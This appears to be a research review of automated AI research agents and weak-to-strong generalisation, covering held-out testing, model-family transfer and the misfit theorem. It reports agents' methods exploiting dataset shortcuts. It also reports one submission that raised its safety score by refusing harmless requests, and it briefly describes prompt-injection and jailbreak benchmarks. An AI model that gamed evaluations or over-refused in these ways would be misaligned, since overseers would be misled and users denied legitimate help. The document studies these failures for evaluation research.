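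Counting answers is legitimate when there are many independent attempts at the same problem. But a supervisor may have only one solution to judge, so Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues avoided comparing several answers at test time in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*.

Wen and colleagues transferred two methods that agents had developed on chat, so neither was designed around these shortcuts, though both could still have benefited from them by accident. A CCS probe can pick up any prominent feature that is consistent within each pair, and on coding that could be the author's style. The maths result is probably safer, because a student that judges one solution at a time can't count answers. To check the coding result, researchers could test whether the student still separates correct from incorrect solutions when the same model wrote all of them.

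### Other model pairs

No one has reported running the agents' methods with a different pair of small models, which would take less compute than most other transfer tests. Wen and colleagues expect problems with transfer in both directions between small and large models. Ideas that work on small models might do worse on large ones than ideas the agents would find by working on large models directly, and an idea that needs good zero-shot predictions might fail on small models.

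Some human-designed methods have been tested more thoroughly. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers that the network rates most likely to be correct. They trained the network on gold labels from MMLU, applied it unchanged to five other multiple-choice datasets, and repeated this with eight students from two model families.

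The figures here are the share of the gain from gold-label training that each method recovered, measured from the untrained student instead of the weak teacher, so they are not PGRs. Training on randomly chosen weak labels recovered between 12% and 91%, depending on the student, while training on the trusted labels recovered between 93% and 114%. The difference between trusted and gold labels was not statistically significant in five of the eight cases, and in one the trusted labels were significantly better.

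The network also transferred from one maths dataset to another. It did worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that what it learns about trust depends partly on the format. Their test was harder than the April one in that they moved a trained network instead of retraining everything. However, their method needs gold labels from a related task, which the agents' methods don't.

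The best evidence that agents' methods can still work on a different model comes from the August study of other alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues reran their selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones used in the search, and the improvements persisted for all ten failures. But these methods did not use a weak supervisor, so they could not fail because of a poor match between teacher and student. The agents also had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

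Searching on the large model directly would avoid the transfer from small models to large ones. In the same study, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 act as the researcher for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the resulting model came close to the released one on the ten failures, though they measured only those failures. A weak-to-strong search could work the same way, but each trial would need more compute, and the large model's task would need gold labels.

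### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, using data on which chat replies are preferred as more helpful. Their best configuration raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's plain-language summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder also calls it the best. But Wen and colleagues name the posterior method, which scored 0.78 on chat, well below the top score. They are almost certainly right, because they blame the result on weak preference margins from the base model, and the posterior method is the only one of the five methods with pseudocode that uses those margins.

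The agents' top method has apparently never had a production test. The same method probably failed both on coding and on Sonnet 4, which is weaker evidence against the agents' methods in general than failures of two different methods would be.

How small the gain was is also hard to tell, because Wen and colleagues don't give the scores of the weak teacher or the ceiling. Without those scores, readers can't convert the 0.5-point gain into a PGR. The PGR would be 0.5 if the gap between the two scores was one point, and 0.05 if it was ten.

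When the strong model's margin is small, meaning that it gives the two answers similar probabilities, it can't overturn a weak label. If the teacher labels 60% of true items and 30% of false ones "true", a "false" label flips only when the strong model's probability of "true" is above about 0.64, and a "true" label flips only when it is below about 0.33. If every probability falls between these values, no label flips, and the student learns much the same as it would from plain training.

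That would explain why the method did no harm on Sonnet 4 but made results worse on coding. The strong model's guesses on coding were probably confident enough to overturn labels but wrong too often, while its guesses on the production data were too weak to overturn many.

### Overfitting or poor elicitation

Luck in the search may well have inflated the 0.78, but this kind of overfitting can't fully explain the Sonnet 4 result. The method also reached 0.75 on maths (assuming it was the runner-up), where the agents had not developed it.

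Overfitting could also mean that the method works only when the strong model's quick guesses are good. This was true of all the original models and data the agents tested, so they had no reason to avoid relying on it. Wen and colleagues partly accept this reading, noting that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models at hand.

However, they suspect that the immediate problem was how they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions about the replies. The opinions themselves may have been good. They tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B" as a single token (a word or piece of a word). They neither let the model reason before choosing nor compared the probabilities it gives to longer continuations.

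Decent evidence supports this view. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to get usable preference labels from the same base model. They also found that asking Llama models directly, even with a carefully optimised prompt, often did no better than guessing on tasks where ICM did well.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt greatly affect accuracy. On Alpaca, a dataset of chat preferences, adding a single example with a random label brought Llama 3.1 70B to within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On school maths problems, four randomly labelled examples raised a smaller Llama model's accuracy by about 10 points. Because the labels were random, the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced.

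The ICM result is not entirely solid, though. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the released ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble.

Their work also suggests another explanation for the Sonnet 4 result. With about 2,000 training items, their simple elicitation methods nearly matched gold labels. With about 30,000 items, training on gold labels gained roughly 10 more points, while most elicitation methods gained little or nothing. Large datasets probably teach a model something new, which elicitation can't do. If the production dataset was large, the posterior method might have added little even with excellent margins.

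Poor elicitation still seems the most likely immediate cause, but a method that works only when the strong model's quick guesses are already good is limited. The coding result shows much the same limitation, and it didn't involve a production system.

Repeating the Sonnet 4 trial with better margins would help separate the explanations. The team could add a few examples to the prompt or let the model reason first, change nothing else, and check the new margins against a sample of gold labels. If the margins became about as accurate as Qwen's were on the original chat data and the gain appeared, elicitation was the problem. If the margins improved that much but the gain stayed near zero, either the method depends on something else about its original setting or the production task left little room for improvement. Running the human-tuned baselines on the same data would help tell these two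 apart.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment in the opposite direction by weakening Qwen's margins on the original chat data until they resembled Sonnet 4's, then rerunning the method. If its PGR fell to that of plain training, weak margins would be enough to explain the failure.

### Stress tests of related techniques

The maths, coding and chat testbeds in some ways make things easier for methods that draw on the strong model's existing knowledge. In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues published harder datasets and tested a range of techniques on them, including CCS, simple prompting, prompting with the model's own earlier answers as examples, and probes trained on a much easier task with gold labels. They also tried combining techniques and averaging many probes. None was reliable across the datasets.

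Some of the datasets had a prominent feature unrelated to the right answer, and how much it hurt performance depended on how prominent it was. On maths problems, a character's agreement with one solution lowered most methods' scores by over 10 percentage points, but extra exclamation marks and other odd punctuation usually lowered them by less than 5, and a change of tense by less than 2.

The researchers asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. Averaging probes solved a similar problem with political statements but did not solve this one.

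Other datasets had unbalanced classes. The researchers trained methods on sequences of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When the training data was 99% or 100% safe, only the probe trained on an easy task, which never saw this data, achieved an ROC AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

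On maths, imbalance made CCS perform significantly worse when every training solution was right, but to the researchers' surprise, CCS did as well or better when every solution was wrong.

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The researchers used a measure that equals 50% when the scores for both kinds of statement have the same distribution and approaches 100% when the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method scored below 60%, and one marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

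In these tests, Canavan and colleagues used gold labels to choose which end of a CCS probe's direction means "true", an advantage that someone supervising a model on a task without gold labels wouldn't have.

None of the techniques was a weak-to-strong method, so the results are only indirect evidence about the agents' methods. The results are most relevant to the agents' CCS method, which starts with the same kind of probe but also uses weak labels as guidance.

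Weak labels don't always stop a student from relying on the wrong feature. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied data in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer, as when most photographs of cows show pastures. The exceptions, such as cows in deserts, form a minority group. In their theoretical model, a student with enough weak labels always beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher however much data it has, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments on real classification tasks supported this.

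Liu and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy, retraining the student on the items it is most confident about. This helped consistently across ten model pairs. Several of the agents' methods also favour confident items, though mostly those the teacher is confident about, so they may be somewhat more robust than plain training.

Unbalanced classes would matter for spotting rare malicious commands, where each item is labeled separately. They should matter less for chat preferences, where showing each pair in both orders balances the labels.

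Items without a right answer could be a particular problem for the CCS method. If two replies are equally good, the student should give each a probability of 0.5, but the method's last training stage gives that prediction the lowest possible fitness score. The method would therefore push the student towards confident predictions on questions that have no right answer. The method's pseudocode and the stress-test datasets are public, so testing this should be fairly easy, but no one appears to have done it.

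## Holding out datasets, model families and task types

Burns and colleagues checked their student models against gold labels many times during development, but they held out GPT-4 and about half of their 22 language datasets. They tuned their methods' settings on only 8 datasets, using smaller models.

This gives some protection to their best-known result, the median PGR of nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss. The student was GPT-4, which was not used in the tuning. At least 11 of the 22 datasets must score at or above the median, and only eight were used for tuning, so at least three of those 11 were not. That is a weak guarantee, and readers can't judge how closely the untouched datasets resemble the others because the paper's graphs omit the dataset names.

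All of the models also came from one family with the same pretraining data. EleutherAI's replication in effect tested other families, though its weak result for the confidence loss may be due to the model sizes rather than the families.

### What each kind of held-out test can detect

Holding something out means keeping it out of every step that shapes or selects a method. Researchers can hold out items, datasets, task types, model families or model sizes.

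| Held out | Overfitting it can expose | Overfitting it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the same dataset | Lucky scores and leaked labels | Shortcuts that run through the whole dataset |
| Datasets of the same task type | Shortcuts and settings that suit one dataset | Patterns common to all such datasets, such as raters' liking for long replies |
| Task types | Dependence on a format, such as two replies that can swap places | Dependence on particular models |
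| Model families | Dependence on one developer's data or training recipe | Anything the families have in common, including much of their pretraining text |
| Model sizes | Dependence on how good the student's own guesses are, or on the size of the performance gap | Quirks shared by a family's small and large models |

A new item can share a passage or question with items already seen. Burns and colleagues therefore always put items that share a passage or question in the same half when they split a dataset between teacher and student.

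The harder maths and coding items in the April 2026 experiment belong between the first two rows, because the problems were new but the shortcuts still worked. A new dataset is a better test if other people built it by a different process.

### How the August 2026 study tested its methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is the fullest test so far of a search with several layers of held-out evaluation. Its agents worked on measured failures such as deception, without a weak supervisor, so it provides only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong methods.

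For each of ten failures, Chen and colleagues gave the agents three to five benchmarks to improve. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This resembles PGR, with the untrained model in place of the teacher and a perfect score in place of the ceiling. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on each of two others has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.2. If the score on any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero.

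Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in three further ways:

1. **A benchmark the agents never saw.** It had to measure the same kind of failure in new circumstances. For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it believes when under pressure. The held-out test was DeceptionBench, which gives models other incentives to deceive.
2. **Multi-turn audits.** An auditing tool called Petri had one model invent new scenarios and question the trained model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10.
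3. **Larger models.** The researchers applied each selected method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one used in the search.

Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing, the agents optimised against fairly simple tests, while the held-out benchmark had the model act as an agent with tools. For power seeking, the held-out test was just a different set of text-adventure games from a collection the agents were already optimising against.

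For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no real effect there, the chance of this happening all ten times would be about one in a thousand. The selected methods also beat the untrained model in almost every audit, and their benefit persisted on the larger models.

Scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The study had a check for lost ability, but it used only 200 items and would reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

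### What happened with only one benchmark

The study also tested whether agents need several benchmarks by giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve. The team's winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. On the two other prompt-injection benchmarks that agents normally optimise, it achieved −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model worse on one and barely changed it on the other.

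Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the possible improvement on the three benchmarks. When they tested each team's winning method on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

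This is a strong reason to search on several datasets at once. Wen and colleagues also recommend this, having used only the chat testbed in their April experiment. That testbed draws on more than one dataset, but the agents received one combined score for one task type, so they could raise the score without improving on every dataset.

Adding benchmarks doesn't help if the same loophole works on all of them. In a later run, Chen's agents improved ten safety measures together on a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, while the best one the researchers accepted reached 21.6 and did worse on nine of the ten measures. The higher score came partly from refusing harmless requests. Holding out one of the ten measures would probably not have exposed this, because refusing more makes a model look safer on nearly all of them. The researchers caught it with a separate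 check on how the model treated harmless requests.

In a weak-to-strong search, reply length could play the same role. If the better reply is usually the longer one in every chat dataset, a student that has learned to prefer longer replies will also pass a test on a new chat dataset. Researchers would need some test items where the shorter reply is better.

### When a held-out benchmark picks the winner

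Because Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, it became validation data even though no agent saw it. The chosen method's score on it is biased upwards for the same reason as the best score in a search. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average, so a score at 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.035. If the errors are independent, the best of three equally good methods will on average score about 0.03 too high. This bias is small, much smaller than the selection bias from 150 methods, but researchers can avoid it by testing the chosen method on something new.

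The same thing can happen more slowly if researchers see a poor held-out result, change the agents' instructions, and run the search again. The held-out data has then influenced the second search, although no agent had access to it. Once somebody acts on a held-out result, later results on that dataset are no longer fully clean. This would also apply to a public test set that many teams use for years.

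The audits also show how much of a search's progress carries over. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four leaderboard positions. Lower audit scores are safer.

| | Untrained | Bottom 1% | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard were already about as safe as the winners. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a general pattern. The researchers offer several explanations for this result, including that small models may not be able to get much safer. But the later part of a search may improve the search score and little else, and only a test outside the search would reveal that.

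### Why one model family is not enough

Both models in the April experiment came from the Qwen family, and research on reinforcement learning has shown that results from a single family can be misleading. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that research, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the apparent benefit of training did not come from learning from correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards.

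One explanation is that Qwen had seen the problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME. Other researchers emphasize how the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing behaviors, and some have found gains in other model families, so the cause is still disputed.

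A model's version can matter as well as its family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found only marginal gains for the chat-trained version of the same Qwen model. The chat format had artificially lowered the base version's starting score, and much of that version's improvement came from adapting to the format. The April student was also a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that the larger Qwen3-8B improved a lot when trained with incorrect rewards, though it showed weaker signs of memorisation than the older Qwen model.

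These experiments did not involve weak supervisors, and Wen and colleagues took steps to stop models from solving their testbeds from memory. The agents' methods may work well on other model families, but testing more Qwen models could not have revealed the problem with random rewards.

*CritICL* measures how much effectiveness a technique can lose from one model family to another. It compares showing a large model critiques of small models' mistakes with showing it five ordinary worked examples. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks.

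| Large model | Ordinary examples | Critiques from the other family | Critiques from its own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 |

Switching to the other model family preserved a little over half of the gain in both directions. The rest was probably lost because models make more similar kinds of mistakes within a family than across families. When the researchers ranked types of mistake by frequency, the correlation between small and large models was about 0.9 within a family and about 0.45 across families.

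The choice of model family can also change which method looks useful. On one text task, Jeon and colleagues tested co-supervised learning, an older method that uses several teachers. With a Llama teacher and student, it reached a PGR of 0.45, against 0.11 for plain training. With a Qwen pair, it reached 0.28, slightly below plain training at 0.30. The performance gap was only about four points for both pairs, but co-supervised learning improved accuracy over plain training by 1.35 points with Llama and not at all with Qwen.

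Results often transfer to other models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) searched for training datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, using only Qwen3-1.7B. About 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models tested. More than 90% worked on Llama models but only 82% on Qwen3-14B, so transfer was harder to a much larger model in the same family than to a different family. However, the standard was low, since any statistically significant effect counted as transfer.

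A held-out model family is also not a completely independent test, because developers train on much of the same public web text. A benchmark that has been online for years may be in every family's training data. If every family has memorised some of the answers, holding out one family won't reveal it. Test items written after all of the models finished pretraining would be safer.

### A design for weak-to-strong search

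A reasonable design for the next weak-to-strong search would use 12 datasets (three from each of four task types) and six model pairs (two from each of three families). The agents could work with two of the task types and two of the families.

The open task types might be comparing chat replies and judging maths solutions, with only one solution per maths problem so that agents can't count answers. The held-out types would be judging code and answers to science questions. Code is a good choice to hold out because agents searching on it can run the programs. Qwen and Llama could be the open families and OLMo the held-out one, since OLMo's developer publishes its training data and researchers could check it for test items. Each family would have one pair with a smaller student and one with a larger student.

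This gives 72 combinations of dataset and model pair:

| | Open families (4 pairs) | Held-out family (2 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Open task types (6 datasets) | 24 for the search and for choosing the winner | 12 that test new models |
| Held-out task types (6 datasets) | 24 that test new tasks | 12 that test both together |

Within the first group, the researchers could withhold one dataset of each type from the agents and use those datasets to choose among the leading methods. The agents would then search on 16 combinations, and the researchers would use 8 to choose a method. They would not use the other 48 until they had committed to one method.

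The table helps to find the cause of a failure. If a method works on new tasks with Qwen and Llama but fails with OLMo even on chat, it probably depends on the models. If it works with OLMo on chat and maths but fails on code with every family, it probably depends on the task. The April trial on Claude Sonnet 4 changed the model, the data and the training system together, which is partly why its failure is hard to interpret.

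A few pairs should probably have a teacher and student from different families, because human supervisors don't belong to any model's family and a student may more easily avoid mistakes unlike its own. These pairs would be an addition to the table, since a pair that combines an open family with the held-out one doesn't fit cleanly in either column.

A plain geometric mean of PGR would be too fragile as the agents' overall score, since a noisy result just below zero in one of the 16 combinations would reduce the whole score to zero. For their ten-measure runs, Chen and colleagues multiplied the share of measures that improved by the geometric mean over those measures. A method that closes a quarter of the gap on eight out of ten measures scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. This score treats a serious loss the same as no change, so they also rejected any method that made one measure significantly worse.

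### How precise six held-out datasets are

The number of held-out datasets limits how precise the final result can be. Suppose a method's true PGR varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of its average over six datasets is then

0.3 / √6 ≈ 0.12

With so few datasets, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way. An average PGR of 0.5 would have an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which is enough to show that a method helps on new tasks but not to distinguish a good method from an excellent one.

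Testing a dataset with six model pairs makes the result for that dataset more reliable but doesn't add any datasets. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 36 datasets.

Even a standard error of 0.12 may be too low, because the six datasets come from only two task types. If the standard deviation between task types is 0.2 and the total is still 0.3, the standard error for a new task type is about 0.17. The single held-out model family can reveal a failure, but it can't show how much results vary between families.

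Comparing two methods on the same datasets is usually more precise than comparing them on different ones, since a dataset that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. If the difference between the agents' method and plain training has a standard deviation of 0.15 across datasets, the standard error of the mean difference over six datasets is about 0.06. The researchers should therefore run plain training and the best human-designed methods on every held-out combination, and report the differences as well as the averages.

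There could also be more held-out datasets than search datasets, because agents need to score every method on the search datasets, while researchers need to test only a few finished methods on the held-out ones. EleutherAI has already shown that testing on about 20 datasets is feasible.

### What researchers may retune on a new dataset

When Wen and colleagues moved two methods to maths and coding, they retuned the settings but kept the components the same. This is sensible for a first test, but a task that nobody can label has no gold labels for choosing settings. If researchers choose settings by their PGR on the new dataset, they measure how well the method could work with gold labels that its users won't have.

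The choice of when to stop training shows how much gold labels can help. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues normally stopped training according to accuracy against weak labels on held-out items, which a real user could also do. With plain training, stopping at the best point according to gold labels would have raised PGR by another 10 percentage points. That would have been 15 points higher than never stopping early, so stopping by weak labels gave only about a third of the possible gain.

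Weak labels are an imperfect guide because they reward a student for copying the teacher's mistakes. They can also misstate the share of items that are true. The confidence loss depends on this share, and for unbalanced datasets Burns and colleagues suggest estimating it from the weak model's predictions. Suppose that only 20% of items are true, and the teacher labels 60% of true items and 30% of false ones "true". The teacher will then label 36% of all items "true", nearly twice the correct share.

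A fair test could let settings depend on anything that a real user would have:

- gold labels from the search datasets
- weak labels and unlabelled items from the new dataset
- training losses, and how consistent the student's answers are

The simplest approach is to choose all settings on the search datasets and use them unchanged on the held-out ones. It might be better to fix a rule, such as "stop when agreement with the weak labels stops rising", that can produce different settings for each dataset. The agents would then have to find rules that work without gold labels, which is closer to what people want from them.

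Some changes are unavoidable, such as writing a new prompt or replacing a step that swaps two chat replies. The researchers could write these changes down before scoring anything. They could also give an agent the new dataset, without gold labels or scores, and a time limit for adapting the method. A lab that uses these methods on real problems would probably have agents to do this too.

A second result, with settings chosen using gold labels, would be useful. If a method scores 0.3 with settings carried over and 0.7 with the best settings, the idea works on the new task but its users would not know how to set it up. If both scores are near zero, better tuning won't help.

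### What the extra tests cost

Adding datasets takes more compute in weak-to-strong research than it did for Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained one model for about 30 minutes and then ran several benchmarks on it. A weak-to-strong method has to train a new student for each dataset and model pair, so scoring a method on all 16 search combinations takes 16 training runs. If training accounted for most of the $18,000 that the April search cost, trying the same number of methods on all 16 combinations could cost up to about $290,000.

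Most methods don't need all 16 runs, though. The scoring service could first run each method on four combinations, one dataset of each type with one model pair from each family, and continue only with the best tenth. For 150 methods, this would take 600 runs for the first stage and 180 for the second, instead of 2,400. The agents would get noisier scores from the first stage, and the service might drop some good methods, particularly ones that do badly on one of the four combinations by chance.

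Alternatively, the agents could use the original budget on fewer methods. The audit results suggest this might lose fairly little, since methods from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well outside the search as the winners did.

The final test takes little compute by comparison. Each method typically needs 48 training runs on the untouched combinations, or less than 100 hours in total if each run takes under two hours, as in April. Training the teachers and ceiling models would take up to 96 more runs, but the researchers could reuse those models for every method they test. The agents' top chat method would need 768 runs instead of 48, because it trains 16 students each time.

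## High scores and explanations of why a method works

Tests on held-out datasets and model families still need gold labels. One argument concludes that scores from such tests are not enough to justify using a method where it is most needed, and that people also need an explanation of why it works:

1. Where people need these methods, no gold labels exist.
2. Trust in a method must therefore come from tests on other tasks.
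3. Those tests carry over only if the new task shares whatever made the method work on the old ones.
4. Knowing whether it does requires an explanation of why the method worked.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training AI agents to do research. If nobody can evaluate an agent's performance on the real task, nobody can directly measure whether training on an easier task carried over to it. Researchers must then either understand generalisation well enough to predict it or find a way to evaluate the real task.

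### Where the argument is weak

Some gold labels are usually available. Experts might label a few hundred items at great expense, and some answers become known later, as when code that looked safe crashes. With 300 gold labels, researchers could measure a student's accuracy to within about five percentage points and judge the method by that. The argument therefore concerns tasks that even experts can't label.

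The new task can also provide some evidence without labels, such as whether a student still prefers the same chat reply when the order of the two is swapped. But a student that always prefers the longer reply would pass this check, so such checks can rule a method out but give little reason to trust it.

A method might also succeed on a new task for a different reason than it did on earlier ones, but the earlier tests would have given no reason to expect this.

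People often rely on things nobody can explain, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it had helped many patients, and they did so for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Perhaps an oversight method that had worked on many datasets would deserve the same trust.

Trusting a method because of its test results is reasonable as long as the new task resembles the tested ones, as aspirin's later patients resembled its earlier ones. If a method beat its teacher on all 36 datasets drawn at random from some population, researchers could be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 8% of that population. But nobody can label the target task, and a sample of test datasets can't include such a task, however large the sample is.

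Researchers can partly get around this by looking for trends, for example by making the student stronger relative to the teacher and measuring how the performance gap recovered (PGR) changes. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks but fell on chess. To extend the trend to superhuman models, researchers would have to know whether their task is more like the language tasks or more like chess.

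Broad testing can also miss the conditions under which a method fails. The shortcuts that Wen and colleagues' agents found on maths and coding passed the out-of-distribution tests. But knowing that a program marks the most common answer as correct is enough to explain why it works, without any theory, and to see that it will fail when there is only one answer to judge.

So the explanation can be quite simple. For the posterior method, it is enough to know that the program uses the strong model's quick guesses to overrule weak labels. Anyone who knew that could have checked the guesses before the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, instead of diagnosing the problem afterwards.

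Explanations can be wrong too, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for the idea that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds what a model takes to be true. A useful explanation makes predictions, which researchers can check only on tasks with gold labels. Testing alone therefore seems enough for new tasks similar to those already tested. For tasks that nobody can label, researchers also need an explanation, preferably one that has survived attempts to refute it.

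### Whether many ideas can replace research taste

In research, "taste" is the ability to sense which ideas will work before trying them. Wen and colleagues doubt that automated search needs it. They argue that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, a varied set of directions might work as well. Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that cheap experiments could let agents find by brute force what a researcher with very good taste would have found. The bottleneck would then be evaluating ideas rather than proposing them.

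Wen and colleagues also remark that an elegant idea, such as modelling the probability that each weak label is correct, might do worse than simply training a student on its own predictions. This example is not very convincing, because they give no score for the simple alternative, and the elegant idea, their posterior method, had the second-highest of their five published scores.

In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then drop it for something better. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers' taste made no visible difference. Across the ten alignment failures in the study, how widely the agents explored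 was also unrelated to how well they scored.

The agents still relied on years of human judgement about what was worth trying, because every run began with a survey of published research and the agents tended to settle on whatever approach dominated it. For sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs), 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a paper from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy search, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

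Trying everything also works only when trials are short. At 30 minutes of training per method, 150 trials take about 75 hours on one GPU. If each trial took a week, running them in sequence would take nearly three years. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time. They suggest training a model to forecast which ideas will work before anyone runs them, which would amount to automating taste. On a task without gold labels, even short trials wouldn't help much, because researchers couldn't tell which of the 150 methods to keep.

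Wen and colleagues have so far found the agents' methods understandable, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify, and they worry that science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to make their work legible.

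Legible work can still lack an explanation. Anyone can read the pseudocode for the CCS method without learning why it scored so well.

### The misfit theorem

Theorists have mostly tried to explain plain weak-to-strong training. One of the clearest results comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call the difference between the trained student's outputs and the teacher's labels the *misfit*, and prove that

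student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22. All three quantities are average squared differences, so an error of 0.22 does not mean the student gets 78% of the items right.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error, as in predicting a numerical rating.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.
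- One of those functions gives the correct answers.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels over the whole data distribution, not just on a sample.

A small example shows why the student improves on the teacher. Suppose the true ratings of four replies are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The strong model's features separate the first two replies from the last two but don't distinguish the replies within each pair, so the student has to give both replies in a pair the same rating. The teacher's ratings are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The student's closest fit to them is the average of each pair, which gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The teacher's error is 0.19 and the misfit is 0.065. The student's error is the difference between them, 0.125. It is lower than the teacher's because the student can't reproduce the teacher's inconsistent ratings within each pair and averages them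 instead.

The proof uses the same idea in geometric form. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the set. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth.

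This is attractive for oversight because anyone can measure misfit without gold labels. If the assumptions hold, a user knows that the student's error is at least 0.08 lower than the teacher's, even without knowing either error. But the user cannot confirm without gold labels that the student can represent the correct answers.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples and for students that can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms that shrink slowly. One is proportional to the fourth root of 1/n, where n is the number of weakly labelled items. For 10,000 items that root is 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 in the example even before multiplying by any constants. But in their experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely.

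Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, for which researchers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to this case, but only for an unusual kind of training in which the student uses the reverse KL loss and combines many output layers, about 100 in some of the experiments. Reverse KL also did best in the comparisons by Lang and colleagues, but this match may be a coincidence, since the students they trained did not use the combined output layers.

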